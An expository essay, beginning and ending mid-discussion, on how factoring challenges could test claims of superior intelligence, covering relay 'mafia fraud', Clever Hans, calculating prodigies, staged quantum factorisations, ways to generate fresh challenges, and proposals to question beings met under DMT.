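| Superior being | 1 in a billion | 1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Hidden help | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 9,999 in 10,000 |
| Ordinary person, unaided | almost 1 | about 10⁻¹⁴⁷ | practically 0 |

The right answer to one multiplication makes a superior being about 100,000 times more probable, because it rules out an unaided ordinary person. But a superior being and a person with hidden help are equally likely to answer correctly (a likelihood ratio of 1), so hidden help is still 10,000 times more likely than a superior being, as it was before the test.

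The web essay *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate* reaches much the same view about the published RSA challenge numbers. It considers "machine-elves" so unlikely to exist independently that correct factors would only prove that someone had stolen the answers or hacked a computer. "Prove" is a little strong, because correct factors would also make the elves more likely to be real, but theft or hacking would remain the likelier explanation if one accepts the essay's starting odds.

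Someone may well reject these starting odds. A believer who starts by giving the being one chance in a thousand will consider it 100 times more likely than hidden help, both before and after the test. The believer and the sceptic will agree that no ordinary person did this alone, but the test won't narrow their disagreement about whether the being or hidden help was responsible. The sceptic can't accuse the believer of misreading the evidence, because it supports both explanations equally.

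A correct answer may even slightly favour help over a superior being as the explanation. A helper with the right hardware will factor the number, but a superior being might not care to, or might be good at things other than arithmetic. If a superior being would answer only one time in ten, the odds in favour of help rise to 100,000 to 1.

Setting a second number of the same kind does little to change the odds, because hidden help that works once will probably work again. If help instead failed half the time, independently on each occasion, fourteen passes in a row would be enough to overturn odds of 10,000 to 1, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. To change the odds, the tester has to do something that would make hidden help fail but leave a superior being unaffected.

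### Two grandmasters and a radio link

A weak chess player can do respectably against grandmasters by playing two at once in separate rooms, with White against one and Black against the other. She copies the first grandmaster's opening move in her game against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. The grandmasters are playing each other, so she must either win one game and lose the other or draw both. Each opponent could correctly conclude that her moves came from grandmaster skill, but would be wrong to credit her with it.

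This is a *relay*, in which she passes the question to a hidden third party and returns the answer as her own. Cryptographers found the same problem in schemes for proving identity. In the 1987 conference paper *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio examined a scheme in which people identify themselves by showing that they know a secret number, without revealing it.

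A toy version can use the number 91. Alice's secret is 5, and her public number is its square, 25. She picks another number at random, such as 10, squares it, divides by 91, and sends the remainder, 9. The checker then asks at random for either the 10 or 10 times her secret, which is 50. He checks the reply by squaring it and dividing by 91. 10² should leave a remainder of 9, and 50² should leave 43, the same as 9 × 25. An impostor can prepare for either question but not both, so each round catches him half the time, and his chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. In real use, a semiprime with hundreds of digits replaces 91, and working out the secret from the public number is as hard as factoring that semiprime.

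A cheat can pass every round by relaying the questions to someone who can answer them. In Desmedt and his colleagues' example, a customer is paying by this method at a restaurant that belongs to a gang, while another gang member is choosing a diamond at a jeweller's. The jeweller's questions go over a secret radio link to the restaurant, which puts them to the customer as its own, and the customer's answers come back the same way. The jeweller concludes that the customer is standing in front of him, and the customer notices nothing. Desmedt and his colleagues called this the "mafia fraud" because Adi Shamir, one of the scheme's inventors, had told a reporter that he could visit a Mafia-owned store a million times without the owners learning to impersonate him.

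*Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) adds a variant in which the person with the secret is a willing accomplice, who answers a border officer's questions by radio so that somebody else can enter the country. A claimant could similarly pass on answers from a friend with a data centre. The claimant could also get help from someone who doesn't know about the test, by posting the tester's number online as a puzzle and offering a prize for the solution.

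Relaying a factoring problem is easier than relaying an identity check. The mafia fraud works only while the customer is at the till, because the jeweller asks different questions each time and old answers can't be reused. A factor remains correct, so the claimant needs only one exchange of messages with a helper at any time before the deadline, and a 150-digit prime fits in a text message.

Asking the source to identify itself as well does not prevent relaying. Bengio and colleagues mention that many people had proposed two-way identification as a defence, but they explain that whoever is relaying the messages relays the identification too. They also quote the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who observed that a system with no physical check on the person "is identifying the key rather than the individual". Factors identify their finder even less, because Alice's secret is at least supposed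 to belong to her.

### Can a tester shut out help?

The obvious remedy is isolation. Bengio and colleagues suggested putting the identity card in a Faraday cage, a box that blocks radio waves when its door is closed. They admitted that this might not be enough, since conspirators might use ultrasound or a hostile card could conceivably drill its way out. For the chess trick, Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* gives the simpler remedy of making the player stay in her seat until the game is over.

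Someone testing a claimant's ability to factor large numbers could search the claimant, seal the room, and only then generate the number. This would cut off outside help and limit the equipment to whatever was in the room. If the claimant then factored a number the size of RSA-260 in an hour with a pencil, hidden help could explain the result only if the seal had failed.

But people are harder to search and seal than cards, and isolation suits some claims better than others. If the claimant says the superior reasoner is far away and communicates by radio, the cage blocks both the reasoner and the cheat, so the tester can no longer tell them apart. If the claimant says its messages pass through any wall, a pass inside the cage is consistent with both the claim and a hole in the cage, and the tester has to decide which is more likely.

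Deadlines can expose relayed messages in identity checks, but they are less useful for factoring problems. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Thomas Beth and Yvo Desmedt proposed that every step of the exchange happen at a set time, measured by an accurate clock, so that conspirators would have no time to pass messages. A genuine card answers almost at once, so even a small delay is suspicious. Factoring takes so long that the delay from relaying would go unnoticed, since a radio signal can reach the other side of the world in less than a tenth of a second.

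A deadline raises the amount of hardware a helper needs. Stephen Weis's 30 GPU-years for RSA-896 would take about 260,000 GPUs if the tester allowed only an hour, even if the work divided perfectly among them. Few organisations have that many, so a short deadline reduces the number of possible helpers.

Restricting the channel is less promising. The reply must contain enough information to recover a factor, so any link that can carry an honest answer can also carry a relayed one. *Secure object identification* describes a system that hides which of many channels a conversation is using, on the assumption that an attacker cannot relay all of them at once. That might stop an intruder between two honest parties, but it seems useless against a claimant who is taking part in the fraud, since the tester has to tell the claimant where to reply.

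The size of the number matters more than any of these. A claimant who can relay the problem to others could use any computer that someone might lend, so the number must be too large for any of them to factor. *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate* recommends at least 800 digits, to rule out a prank or misdeed by a hobbyist, an RSA employee, Google or the US National Security Agency. A 617-digit number would be enough against published methods.

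The next table gives invented figures for these controls, using the same starting odds as before and assuming that none of the controls affects the superior being.

| Control | Chance that hidden help still works | Help against superior being, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| Isolation that defeats 99 helpers in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100 to 1 |
| A number that 999 helpers in 1,000 cannot factor | 1 in 1,000 | 10 to 1 |
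| Both, if they work independently | 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10 |

So good controls can reverse the verdict, at least on paper. The last row is the most doubtful. An organisation able to factor a 617-digit number in secret would probably also be good at hiding a transmitter, so the two controls tend to fail together and the true figure is less favourable to the being.

The controls also persuade the tester more than anyone else. A tester who generated the number and sealed the room can be fairly sure they did so honestly, but a stranger who reads about it later has to consider that the tester was careless, lying, or part of the trick. *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate* similarly acknowledges that the factors of shorter numbers might astonish the person who asked but not impress third parties.

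### Prodigies, twins and special-purpose machines

Suppose that the tester has dealt with all of this, and that the claimant did factor the number alone. The history of mental calculation is still a good reason not to conclude that the claimant has a superior mind in general.

Zerah Colburn, an eight-year-old from Vermont, performed for the public in London in 1812. In the best-known story about him, somebody gave him the number 4,294,967,297 and he factored it in his head as 641 × 6,700,417. The factorization is correct, but the number was a poor test because the answer was known long before Colburn was born, and any of his examiners could have let it slip. The number is 2³² + 1, which Pierre de Fermat had thought was prime. Scientific American's *Extrapolation Gone Wrong* gives 1732 as the year Leonhard Euler factored it.

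It is also easier to factor than its ten digits suggest, because its smaller factor, 641, is only the 116th prime. By a theorem of Euler's, every prime factor of this number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 64, so someone who knows the theorem has to try only 193, 257, 449, 577 and 641. An eight-year-old is unlikely to have known the theorem, but he could have found 641 without it by trying the primes in order.

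Less famous numbers provide better evidence of Colburn's ability. Francis Baily's account, *Zerah Colburn* (1812), written while the boy was in London, describes members of a group taking turns to propose numbers. For 247,483, Colburn gave the factors 941 and 263. For 171,395, he gave seven pairs of factors, from 5 × 34,279 to 413 × 415. He said that 36,083 had no factors. All of these answers are correct, and the seven pairs are the only ones apart from 1 and the number itself. Showing that 36,083 is prime by trial division requires testing 42 primes.

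Baily reports that Colburn, at the age of eight, insisted he did not know how the answers came into his mind. In a memoir published two decades later, Colburn gave a method, which starts from pairs of two-digit endings whose product ends in the same two digits as the number. For 247,483 one such pair is 41 and 63, since 41 × 63 ends in 83. So his inability to explain his answers as a boy did not show that he had no method.

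This is fairly good evidence of a real skill with numbers of about six digits, since the people present chose the numbers and anyone can still check the answers. But Baily repeats a promotional-sounding claim about finding the factors of any number of six or seven figures, and he says he picked out the cases most worth recording. Printed factor tables at the time went past 400,000, so a confederate in the room could have looked up all three numbers above, although nothing suggests that anyone did.

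However he did it, Colburn's ability was narrow. The New England Historical Society tells of a woman who wanted the boy to name the thief who had stolen her silver spoons, something he could not do and did not claim to do. She made the same inference as someone who takes a correct factorisation as a sign of general wisdom.

Scripture divided calculating prodigies into "one-sided" ones, whom he called mere reckoning machines, and "many-sided" ones such as the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. He put Colburn in the one-sided group, which seems harsh, since Colburn later taught languages at a college. Jedediah Buxton, a Derbyshire labourer born in 1702, is a clearer example. He could work out a 28-digit product in his head in a field full of other workers. At a London performance of *Richard III* in 1754, he spent the evening counting David Garrick's words and the dancers' steps. Gauss kept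 inventing new methods as he calculated. Someone who saw only the two men's answers could not have told which of them would change mathematics.

In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks described autistic twins, John and Michael, whom he came across in 1966 exchanging six-figure numbers with evident pleasure. He wrote the numbers down and found that they were all prime. In the passages that the blog Computational Complexity (2009) quotes, Sacks joined in with an eight-digit prime, and after half a minute or more both twins smiled. An hour later they were swapping 20-figure numbers, which Sacks assumed were prime but "had no way of checking".

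Sacks said that he had taken his own numbers from a book of primes. Yamaguchi (2006) pointed out in a letter to a journal that a book listing every prime of up to ten digits would have to contain 455,052,511 of them, which would fill about 91,000 pages at 5,000 to a page. When Yamaguchi asked, Sacks replied that the book and his other materials were lost, and that the list may have stopped at smaller numbers, perhaps eight digits. Yamaguchi does not doubt that the twins had exceptional abilities or that the story is basically true, but he doubts that readers should rely on its details.

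The loss of the materials matters more than the size of the book, because a computer can now test a 20-digit number for primality in an instant, and a list of what the twins said would settle the question. Johnson (2013), in *Oliver Sacks and the Amazing Twins*, regrets that Sacks never tried the twins on numbers that look prime and aren't, and never called in mathematicians to help. By the time Sacks published, the twins had been separated and had lost the ability. The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) writes that recent reporting has found embellishment in many of Sacks's case histories. That is a reason for caution about the twins too, though not evidence about them in particular.

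About one six-digit number in thirteen is prime, so naming an unbroken run of six-digit primes is not luck, but it may have an ordinary explanation. *Savant syndrome and prime numbers*, a later paper by Yamaguchi, suggests that the twins may have used incomplete trial division, which means testing a number against a few small primes and accepting it if none of them divides it. Of the six-digit numbers that are not divisible by any of the fifteen primes up to 47, slightly more than half are prime, and further divisions improve the odds. This method cannot certify 20-digit primes, for which a complete search could involve hundreds of millions of divisions.

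The evidence that the twins could name six-digit primes is moderate, since it comes from one observer, who checked the numbers. There is almost no evidence that they could name 20-digit primes. Even if the whole story were true, it would show that they could recognise primes, not that they could factor. Sacks concluded, in a sentence that Johnson quotes, that the twins seemed to use "a direct cognition—like angels", but he had evidence, at most, that they were good with primes.

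A machine can factor large numbers while being able to do little else. In 1932 the American mathematician D. H. Lehmer built a device from gears with holes in them, a lamp and a photoelectric cell. He used it to factor 1,537,228,672,093,301,419 into 529,510,939 × 2,903,110,321, which no one could plausibly have done by hand in an afternoon. The device could only search for numbers with certain remainders. The number field sieve software that set the recent factoring records is far more powerful but just as specialised. A being could therefore pass a factoring test without being able to solve any other kind of problem.

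If a tester received the factors of a fresh 617-digit number within the hour, and nobody had the answer already, the tester could conclude at most that someone or something involved in producing the answer was extremely good at factoring. The tester could not tell whether the claimant, a go-between, a hidden helper or some unknown being had found the factors, or whether the finder was honest or good at anything else.

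## Answers that were already known

So far the tester could assume that nobody had the answer before the test. Without that assumption, a claimant can pass by already having the answer instead of working it out, which is the *prior-knowledge loophole*. Someone may have published the answer or stolen it. The claimant may have chosen or built the problem. Or the tester may know the answer and give it away, perhaps without noticing.

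### Published answers

In Scott Alexander's 2015 short story *Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person*, the narrator asks two beings he meets on DMT for the factors of a 100-digit number. The number is RSA-100, the smallest of the challenge numbers that RSA Laboratories began publishing in March 1991. The mathematician Arjen Lenstra announced its factors two weeks later, on 1 April, and Alexander prints the same two primes at the end of the story.

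Alexander was writing fiction and needed correct factors for his ending, so a number that had already been factored suited him. It would be worthless as a real test because anyone can find the factors by typing the first dozen digits into a search engine, and they now appear in the story too. A claimant could also compute them, since by 2025 free software running on 32 server cores could factor the number in less than two minutes.

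A tester should always search for a number before using it, but finding nothing doesn't prove that nobody has published its factors. When Zerah Colburn amazed people in London by factoring 4,294,967,297, presumably many of them had never heard that Euler had already factored it.

### Stolen answers

Even if nobody has publicly factored a number, its factors may be on record somewhere. ilSoftware.it's *RSA-260 fattorizzato dopo 35 anni* (2026) explains that the makers of RSA-260 multiplied two large primes and published only the product. RSA Laboratories therefore had the answers to its own challenge, at least briefly. It said it had generated its numbers on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, but outsiders cannot verify this.

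*DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate* calls the RSA numbers useless for questioning machine-elves because their factors could have been stolen. There seems to be no documented case of anyone passing such a test with stolen factors, so the argument depends entirely on how likely theft and elves are before any test.

The pattern of answers can help distinguish a thief from someone who is doing the calculation. A thief with the company's records could give the factors of a 617-digit number as easily as those of the smallest one. By the end of November 2026, people had publicly factored 26 of the 54 numbers, and those were the 26 smallest, as one would expect if they were computing the answers with steadily better machines and software. If a claimant skipped the next 26 and gave the factors of one of the two 617-digit numbers, theft would be a much more serious possibility.

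RSA-260 was the smallest unsolved RSA number for years, and a suspicious reader who saw Eric Lu's post could have wondered whether he had stolen the factor. His later account of the computation makes that much less likely. Root.cz lists 643 GPU-days for choosing the polynomial, 3,813 for sieving and 467 for the matrix. Lu's company also released the software, and in November he factored RSA-270. The most likely explanation of a correct answer for a number of about this size is now several hundred thousand dollars' worth of computing, rather than theft or an unknown being.

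Old public numbers also give everyone a head start. RSA-280, the smallest one still unfactored, has been public since the 1990s. If a tester demands its factors within an hour, the claimant may have started computing them last year, so meeting the deadline doesn't show how much hardware the claimant needed.

### Problems that the claimant chose

A claimant who picks the problem can pick an easy one. In September 2019 the American company Crown Sterling announced that it had broken two 256-bit keys in about 50 seconds on a standard laptop. Such a key contains a semiprime, and anyone who factors it can break the key. But Schneier (2019) pointed out in *Crown Sterling Claims to Factor RSA Keylengths First Factored Twenty Years Ago* that 256 bits had been too small for the RSA challenge even in 1991. The company also said it could break 512-bit keys in as little as five hours, but it did not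 demonstrate this. A team had factored a number of that size in 1999, and Schneier thought the team's methods would take less than five hours on modern machines.

Vesselin Bontchev, commenting on Schneier's post, wrote that the laptop was only a terminal for a rented server with 32 processor cores, which was running CADO-NFS, the free factoring software that Lu later adapted. Another commenter found messages from the program in a video of the event. If they were right, the company did not need to know the factors beforehand, because it had chosen numbers that publicly available methods could factor. An audience unfamiliar with factoring records could easily have mistaken this for a breakthrough.

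According to Schneier's *The Doghouse*, Crown Sterling had earlier declined to publish its results because it thought disclosing a way to break encryption would be irresponsible. But it could have passed a test without disclosing its method. One reader suggested letting anyone send the company a public key and a message encrypted with it, to see whether the company could send back the original message. Schneier himself advised factoring an unsolved RSA challenge number, after which "the entire world will take you seriously".

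This advice is compatible with the view that those numbers are useless, because the two concern different claims. A small company finding a better factoring method would be surprising, but people have found better methods before, and it is arguably more likely than a theft from a destroyed hard drive. Most people would consider machine-elves much less likely than the theft. The same factors could therefore be good evidence for a new method but very poor evidence for elves.

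Physicists have also staged factorisations on quantum computers by using answers they already had. Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding a period. For 91, the starting number 2 gives a period of 12, but someone who already knows the factors can choose 27, which gives a period of only 2. Since 27² = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, the remainders when its powers are divided by 91 go 27, 1, 27, 1. The factors then follow as before, since 27² − 1 = 26 × 28, and 91 shares 13 with 26 and 7 with 28.

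Finding such a short period takes almost no quantum computing. For a large number, the hard part is finding a starting number like 27. This is easy for someone who already knows the factors. If the factors are 13 and 7, for example, they can look for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13 and 6 when divided by 7. Anyone who doesn't know the factors still has to solve the original factoring problem.

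Smolin, Smith and Vargo (2013), in *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer*, showed that every product of two different odd primes has a starting number with period 2. With that starting number, Shor's algorithm needs only a two-qubit circuit that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. A coin toss gives the same results, so they tossed a 1968 penny 20 times to "factor" the 232-digit RSA-768, whose factors another team had found in 2009. They then tossed a commemorative Oklahoma quarter 20 times to "factor" a number of about 6,000 digits, which they must have built from its factors, since nobody can factor a hard number of that size. By the formula they cite, running Shor's algorithm without already knowing the factors would need 1,154 qubits for RSA-768 and 30,002 for the longer number.

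Smolin and colleagues used the coins as a joke to make a serious point, that all previous quantum factoring experiments, including those on 15 and 21, had benefited from the same shortcut to some degree. Physicists called this shortcut "compiling", after the programs that translate instructions into a form a machine can run, but Smolin and colleagues objected that it is "not legitimate for a compiler to know the answer". They recommended judging an experiment by the length of the period it finds rather than the size of the number it factors. They still called the experiments important tiny steps towards a quantum computer.

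Other demonstrations used numbers whose factors are easy to find. Gutmann and Neuhaus looked at a 2024 claim to have factored 2,048-bit numbers on a machine made by the company D-Wave. The paper behind the claim gave ten such numbers, and in each of them the two primes were only 2 or 6 apart. For a small example with primes 6 apart, take 667 = 23 × 29. Adding 9 gives 676, which is 26², so the factors are 26 − 3 and 26 + 3. When the primes are 2 apart, adding 9 gives 8 more than a square, and the factors are one less and one more than that square's root. In both cases, a single square root is enough to find the factors, however long the number is.

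Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program that does this on the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, and ran it on an emulator. It factored all ten numbers, and they calculated that a real VIC-20 would take about 16.5 seconds for each. They also factored 15 and 21 by having their dog, Scribble, bark three times, since 3 is a factor of both.

They also mention a 2019 quantum factorisation of 1,099,551,473,989. Fermat's method factors this number on the first try, because 1,048,595² exceeds it by 36, or 6². The factors are 1,048,595 − 6 and 1,048,595 + 6. As far as Gutmann and Neuhaus could determine, every quantum factorisation up to 2025 had used either a specially constructed number or an ordinary computer to do most of the calculation first. They also note that the physicists behind the early experiments never claimed to be setting records, and that the media added those claims later.

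A tester can try Fermat's method and other quick checks on a number that the claimant supplies, but these cannot rule out every hidden weakness, so refusing the number is safer.

### Answers that the tester gives away

A dog can give a factor of 15 by barking three times, but only because someone who knows the answer arranges for it to stop there. Crowds in Berlin took a similar performance seriously in the early 1900s. Wilhelm von Osten believed he had taught arithmetic to his horse, Clever Hans, which tapped out answers with a hoof. In an investigation published in 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans could usually answer only if the horse could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened a little when the count was right, which cued Hans to stop. They did not mean to signal him, and von Osten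 seems to have been sincere.

A tester's reactions could give away a 150-digit prime one digit at a time, though less easily than a small number of taps. A claimant might say the digits are "coming through" and slide a finger slowly along a row from 0 to 9 while the tester sits opposite with the answer on a sheet of paper. A tiny reaction at each correct digit would be enough. Testers are probably more likely to give the answer away by leaving it in an open file or an old email.

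Pfungst's remedy was to use questioners who did not know the answer. The same remedy adds no difficulty to a factoring test, because the tester can check the reply by multiplying and does not need to know the factors beforehand.

People can also know an answer without remembering where they got it. In 1891 the eleven-year-old Helen Keller wrote a story, "The Frost King", that closely resembled one by Margaret Canby. Somebody had apparently read Canby's story to her about three years earlier, but Keller said she had no memory of it. Few people could memorise a 50-digit prime by accident. Deliberate memorising is a bigger worry when one person is the tester, the go-between and the only witness, as when someone questions a being in a drug vision. That person has to memorise the number to ask about it, and *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate* says people with trained memories can learn 800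 digits in an hour. Anyone who can memorise the question can also memorise the answer, and nobody else can check which they learned first.

### Making a fresh challenge

A *fresh challenge* is a problem made after the claim, so that nobody could have prepared its answer. The claimant can't have found the answer in an earlier publication or stolen it before making the claim. Depending on who makes the problem and how, the claimant could still influence it or the tester could leak the answer.

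The usual way to make a problem with a known answer is to multiply two secret primes. A short program can test random odd 1,024-bit numbers until it finds two primes, which takes moments because about one in 355 is prime. The program then multiplies the two primes, shows the tester only the product and deletes the primes. Gutmann and Neuhaus propose a similar procedure for quantum experiments, in which an uninvolved third party makes ten numbers and discards the factors. Their numbers are deliberately easy, with only 128 or 256 bits, and they point out that a cheap hobbyist computer could factor them.

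The weakness of this method is that everyone else has to trust the program and whoever ran it. After the Crown Sterling announcement, a reader of Schneier's blog posted the product of what he said were two 1,024-bit primes and challenged the company to factor it. Other readers objected that he had generated the primes on a website whose owners could have kept copies. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, added that people would suspect collusion if the company succeeded, and that the company could blame the number if it failed. He also described how a program might appear to choose primes at random while starting from multiples of a secret number, so that an accomplice who knew the secret would have few possibilities to search.

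A program can fail in the same way by accident. From 2006 to 2008, a faulty version of the encryption software in Debian, a widely used operating system, used so little randomness that it could produce only a few tens of thousands of different keys of each type and size. Anyone could generate all of them and look up the supposedly secret factors of a key.

Deleting the factors prevents leaks, but it also leaves the tester without the simplest reply to a claimant who complains that the number was really prime. Fortunately, the tester can still use the remainder test, which shows that 91 is composite because 2⁹⁰ leaves 64 instead of 1. There is no need to write out all 28 digits of 2⁹⁰. Starting with 2 and squaring repeatedly, keeping only the remainder each time, gives:

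| Power of 2 | 2² | 2⁴ | 2⁸ | 2¹⁶ | 2³² | 2⁶⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder on division by 91 | 4 | 16 | 74 | 16 | 74 | 16 |

Since 90 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, the numbers 2⁹⁰ and 16 × 16 × 74 × 4 leave the same remainder, 64. A 2,048-bit number needs only about 2,000 squarings, which a computer does in a fraction of a second.

A remainder other than 1 proves that the number is composite, but a remainder of 1 doesn't prove that it is prime. For example, 3⁹⁰ leaves 1 when divided by 91, which is composite. The Miller–Rabin test, which computers commonly use, also checks an earlier step. Here 3⁴⁵ leaves 27, and 27² leaves 1. If 91 were prime, only 1 and 90 could have squares that leave 1, so 27 shows that 91 is composite. The same 27, which gave a period of 2 earlier, also reveals the factors of 91, but this practically never happens with a large, hard number. For any odd composite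 number, at least three-quarters of the possible starting numbers show that it is composite, so the chance that twenty random ones all fail to do so is less than one in a trillion.

Nobody has to trust the tester if the number to be factored comes from a public source of random digits. The tester announces in advance exactly which digits will count, such as the results of certain lottery draws the following week. Nobody knows the factors, neither side can choose the number, and strangers can check afterwards where the number came from. Cryptographers call this a "nothing-up-my-sleeve" number, and *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate* recommends one when a challenge is too short to convince people by size alone.

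The drawback is that a random number may be easy to factor. A 617-digit number typically has seven or eight different prime factors, the largest averaging about 385 digits and the next about 130, so most such numbers are still very hard to factor completely. But a solver could use the elliptic-curve method to remove all the factors of up to 60 digits, and in roughly one case in five this would leave only a single large prime. If the tester asks for the complete factorisation of three such numbers, the chance that all of them are this easy is less than one in a hundred. Using longer numbers also lowers the chance.

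*Efficient Generation of Shared RSA Keys* (1997), by the cryptographers Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin, describes how several people can make a semiprime together without any of them learning its factors. Suppose three people are making 91. Each picks a secret number, and the secrets add up to 7, though nobody knows the total. Each person then draws a sloping line whose height at 0 is their secret number, and tells the first person its height at 1, the second its height at 2 and the third its height at 3. Each person adds up the heights they receive. If the totals are 9, 11 and 13, they lie on a line whose height at 0 is 7. The three people repeat this with new secrets that add up to 13, and get totals of 14, 15 and 16.

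Each person multiplies their own two totals and announces the result. The three results are 126, 165 and 208. These are a parabola's heights at 1, 2 and 3, and its height at 0 is 7 × 13. For any parabola, the height at 0 is three times the height at 1, minus three times the height at 2, plus the height at 3. Here it is 378 − 495 + 208 = 91. The group now has the product, but nobody has calculated 7 or 13. The real protocol uses very large numbers and adds further random ones, so that nobody can work backwards from the announcements.

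The group also has to check that its number is the product of two primes, using a version of the remainder test that divides the calculation among the members. Even if the members make sure that both totals are odd, two 1,024-bit totals will both be prime only about once in 126,000 tries, so the members first screen out totals with small factors.

This method can still fail if the members collude. The first two people in the example hold 9 and 11, and if they share these numbers, they can extend the line back to 0 and get 7. Boneh and Franklin's protocol protects the factors only if fewer than half of the members collude, and it assumes that everybody follows the instructions. Some later protocols need more computation but work as long as one member is honest, so a sceptic who distrusts everybody else can join the group and be that member.

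A different kind of problem avoids much of this trouble. In his 2006 blog post *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, Aaronson imagines a man on a street corner who claims to be God. A reader suggested that the man could prove it by producing a collision in SHA-1. SHA-1 is a *hash function*, a fixed procedure that turns a file of practically any length into a short string of digits. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output. Collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but a good hash function makes them extremely hard to find. Anyone can check one by running the function on both inputs.

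Aaronson replied that the crowd should choose a hash function that the man "didn't know in advance", to rule out his being "merely" a prophet who had talked to God at some time in the past. The precaution proved sensible in 2017, when researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published a SHA-1 collision. Since then, anyone has been able to pass the reader's version of the test by downloading the two colliding files.

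A tester can use a strong existing hash function, such as SHA-256, and ask for two different inputs that have the same hash and both begin with a long random sentence chosen that day. The tester doesn't know an answer, so can't leak one, and doesn't have to trust anyone with secret primes. As with factoring, though, nobody has proved that the problem is hard.

### Secret methods and hidden helpers

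Aaronson's precaution rules out a prophet who learned only a list of answers. A prophet who learned a method, such as a fast way to factor numbers, could keep answering new challenges without speaking to God again. So could a person, company or government that had discovered such a method and kept it secret.

Discoveries of this kind have stayed secret before. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that his team had known since 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers that other researchers published only around 1990. The rumours about factoring in November 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to rule out a secret method. Reuters' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reports that the agency's cryptographers were reviewing the claim "intensively", although no AI laboratory had publicly made the claim and security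 experts were sceptical. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) adds that Aaronson, whose struck-out comment had set off much of the discussion, asked people not to cite it as confirmation. If somebody had a practical method, a fresh 617-digit number would not expose it, and a somewhat longer one might not either.

A fresh challenge also cannot rule out a hidden helper, since a claimant can pass along a number made five minutes ago as easily as one from 1991. But the helper cannot start working on the number before the tester has made it.

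## The proposal to question beings met under DMT, and what silence would show

DMT (N,N-dimethyltryptamine) is a short-acting psychedelic. Many people who take it describe meeting beings that seem intelligent and independent, and some come away convinced that the beings are real. In a paper written in 2006 and published the next year in the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, Rodriguez, a computer scientist, proposed testing whether they are real by asking them to factor numbers. The person who takes the drug relays the questions and any answers, and is often the tester too. The beings appear only in that person's experience. The most likely outcome is that no answer comes back, so it is important to work out what silence would show.

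### What users report

Estimates of how often people meet these beings vary widely. Rodriguez says that 20 per cent of volunteers met them in Rick Strassman's study at the University of New Mexico in the early 1990s. In *Computational spirits*, Mago, Deane and colleagues (2026) put the figure at half of the volunteers who received high doses in the same study. In *Phenomenology and content of the inhaled N, N-dimethyltryptamine (N, N-DMT) experience*, Lawrence, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2022) found beings in 45.5 per cent of 3,778 reports posted on Reddit. *An Encounter With the Other*, which analysed interviews about 36 experiences, found them in 94 per cent. People who post on a DMT forum or agree to an interview are not a random sample, so none of these figures gives the rate among users in general.

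Users treated the being as intelligent in 72 per cent of the encounter accounts that Lawrence and colleagues counted, as continuing to exist afterwards in 65 per cent and as all-knowing in 19 per cent. Rodriguez thought the similarity of such reports called for an explanation. One possible explanation is that people have similar brains, so the reports need not come from a shared place.

Mago and colleagues suggest how the brain might produce the beings. It tends to attribute an experience to a mind when the experience is full of new information that is hard to explain, and to somebody else's mind when it did not predict the experience as a result of its own actions. They argue that psychedelics make both more likely. Culture then shapes the details. In one study, almost half of the white Western users of ibogaine, another psychedelic, saw television screens, whereas accounts from African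 communities mostly describe ancestors and landscapes. Mago and colleagues have not put their model into mathematical form, which makes it hard to test, and they take no position on whether the beings exist. If their model is right, users would have a strong sense of meeting someone whether or not anyone was there. Rodriguez noted that characters in dreams also seem to act independently, and he wanted evidence that did not depend on how the experience felt.

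### Three interpretations and four experiments

Rodriguez distinguishes three interpretations of the beings. They may be a hallucination that the user invents anew on each visit. They may belong to a private world that stays the same between visits. Or they may live in a world that all users visit and that exists even when no one is observing it.

Rodriguez proposed testing the first interpretation by giving DMT to people who had never heard of it and telling them to expect only sights and sounds. If they never met beings, other people's beings would probably be a product of expectation. He thought Strassman had already run this experiment, because Strassman's volunteers were "unassuming" and some met beings anyway. But later in the same paper, Rodriguez described them as experienced with drugs of this kind, so they may have known what to expect. Even if people who had never heard of DMT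 did meet beings, this would show only that the drug produces the beings without prompting. Rodriguez accepted that it could do this by acting on the parts of the brain that represent human figures.

The other three experiments use factoring. In the one-session version, the user memorises a composite number, asks the beings for one of its prime factors and brings back the answer. The test is meant to distinguish a hallucination from something that can calculate outside the user's mind. Rodriguez chose a calculation because a user who gave the beings a word and got the same word back might have remembered it.

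He concedes that a correct factor would not prove that the beings exist, because the drug might have improved the user's own mathematical abilities. *Break Out of the Simulation Day* (2019), a post on the blog Qualia Computing, likewise warns that a tester might discover a new use for the drug instead of new beings. The post applies this warning only to moderately difficult problems, and argues that a being that factored a 3,000-digit number in ten seconds would have to exist outside the user's mind. That seems reasonable, although saying the number at one digit per second would take the user 50 minutes.

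The two-session version is meant to show that the beings' world persists between visits. The user gives them the number, asks them not to reveal the answer yet, and collects it on a second visit. But this makes cheating easier, since the user can factor the number between sessions. Supervision could keep the user away from computers, but couldn't stop them from trying to factor the number in their head. Rodriguez also hoped to show that time passes in the other world, by setting a number that takes a long time to factor. He admitted that this would be hard to judge without knowing what method the beings use.

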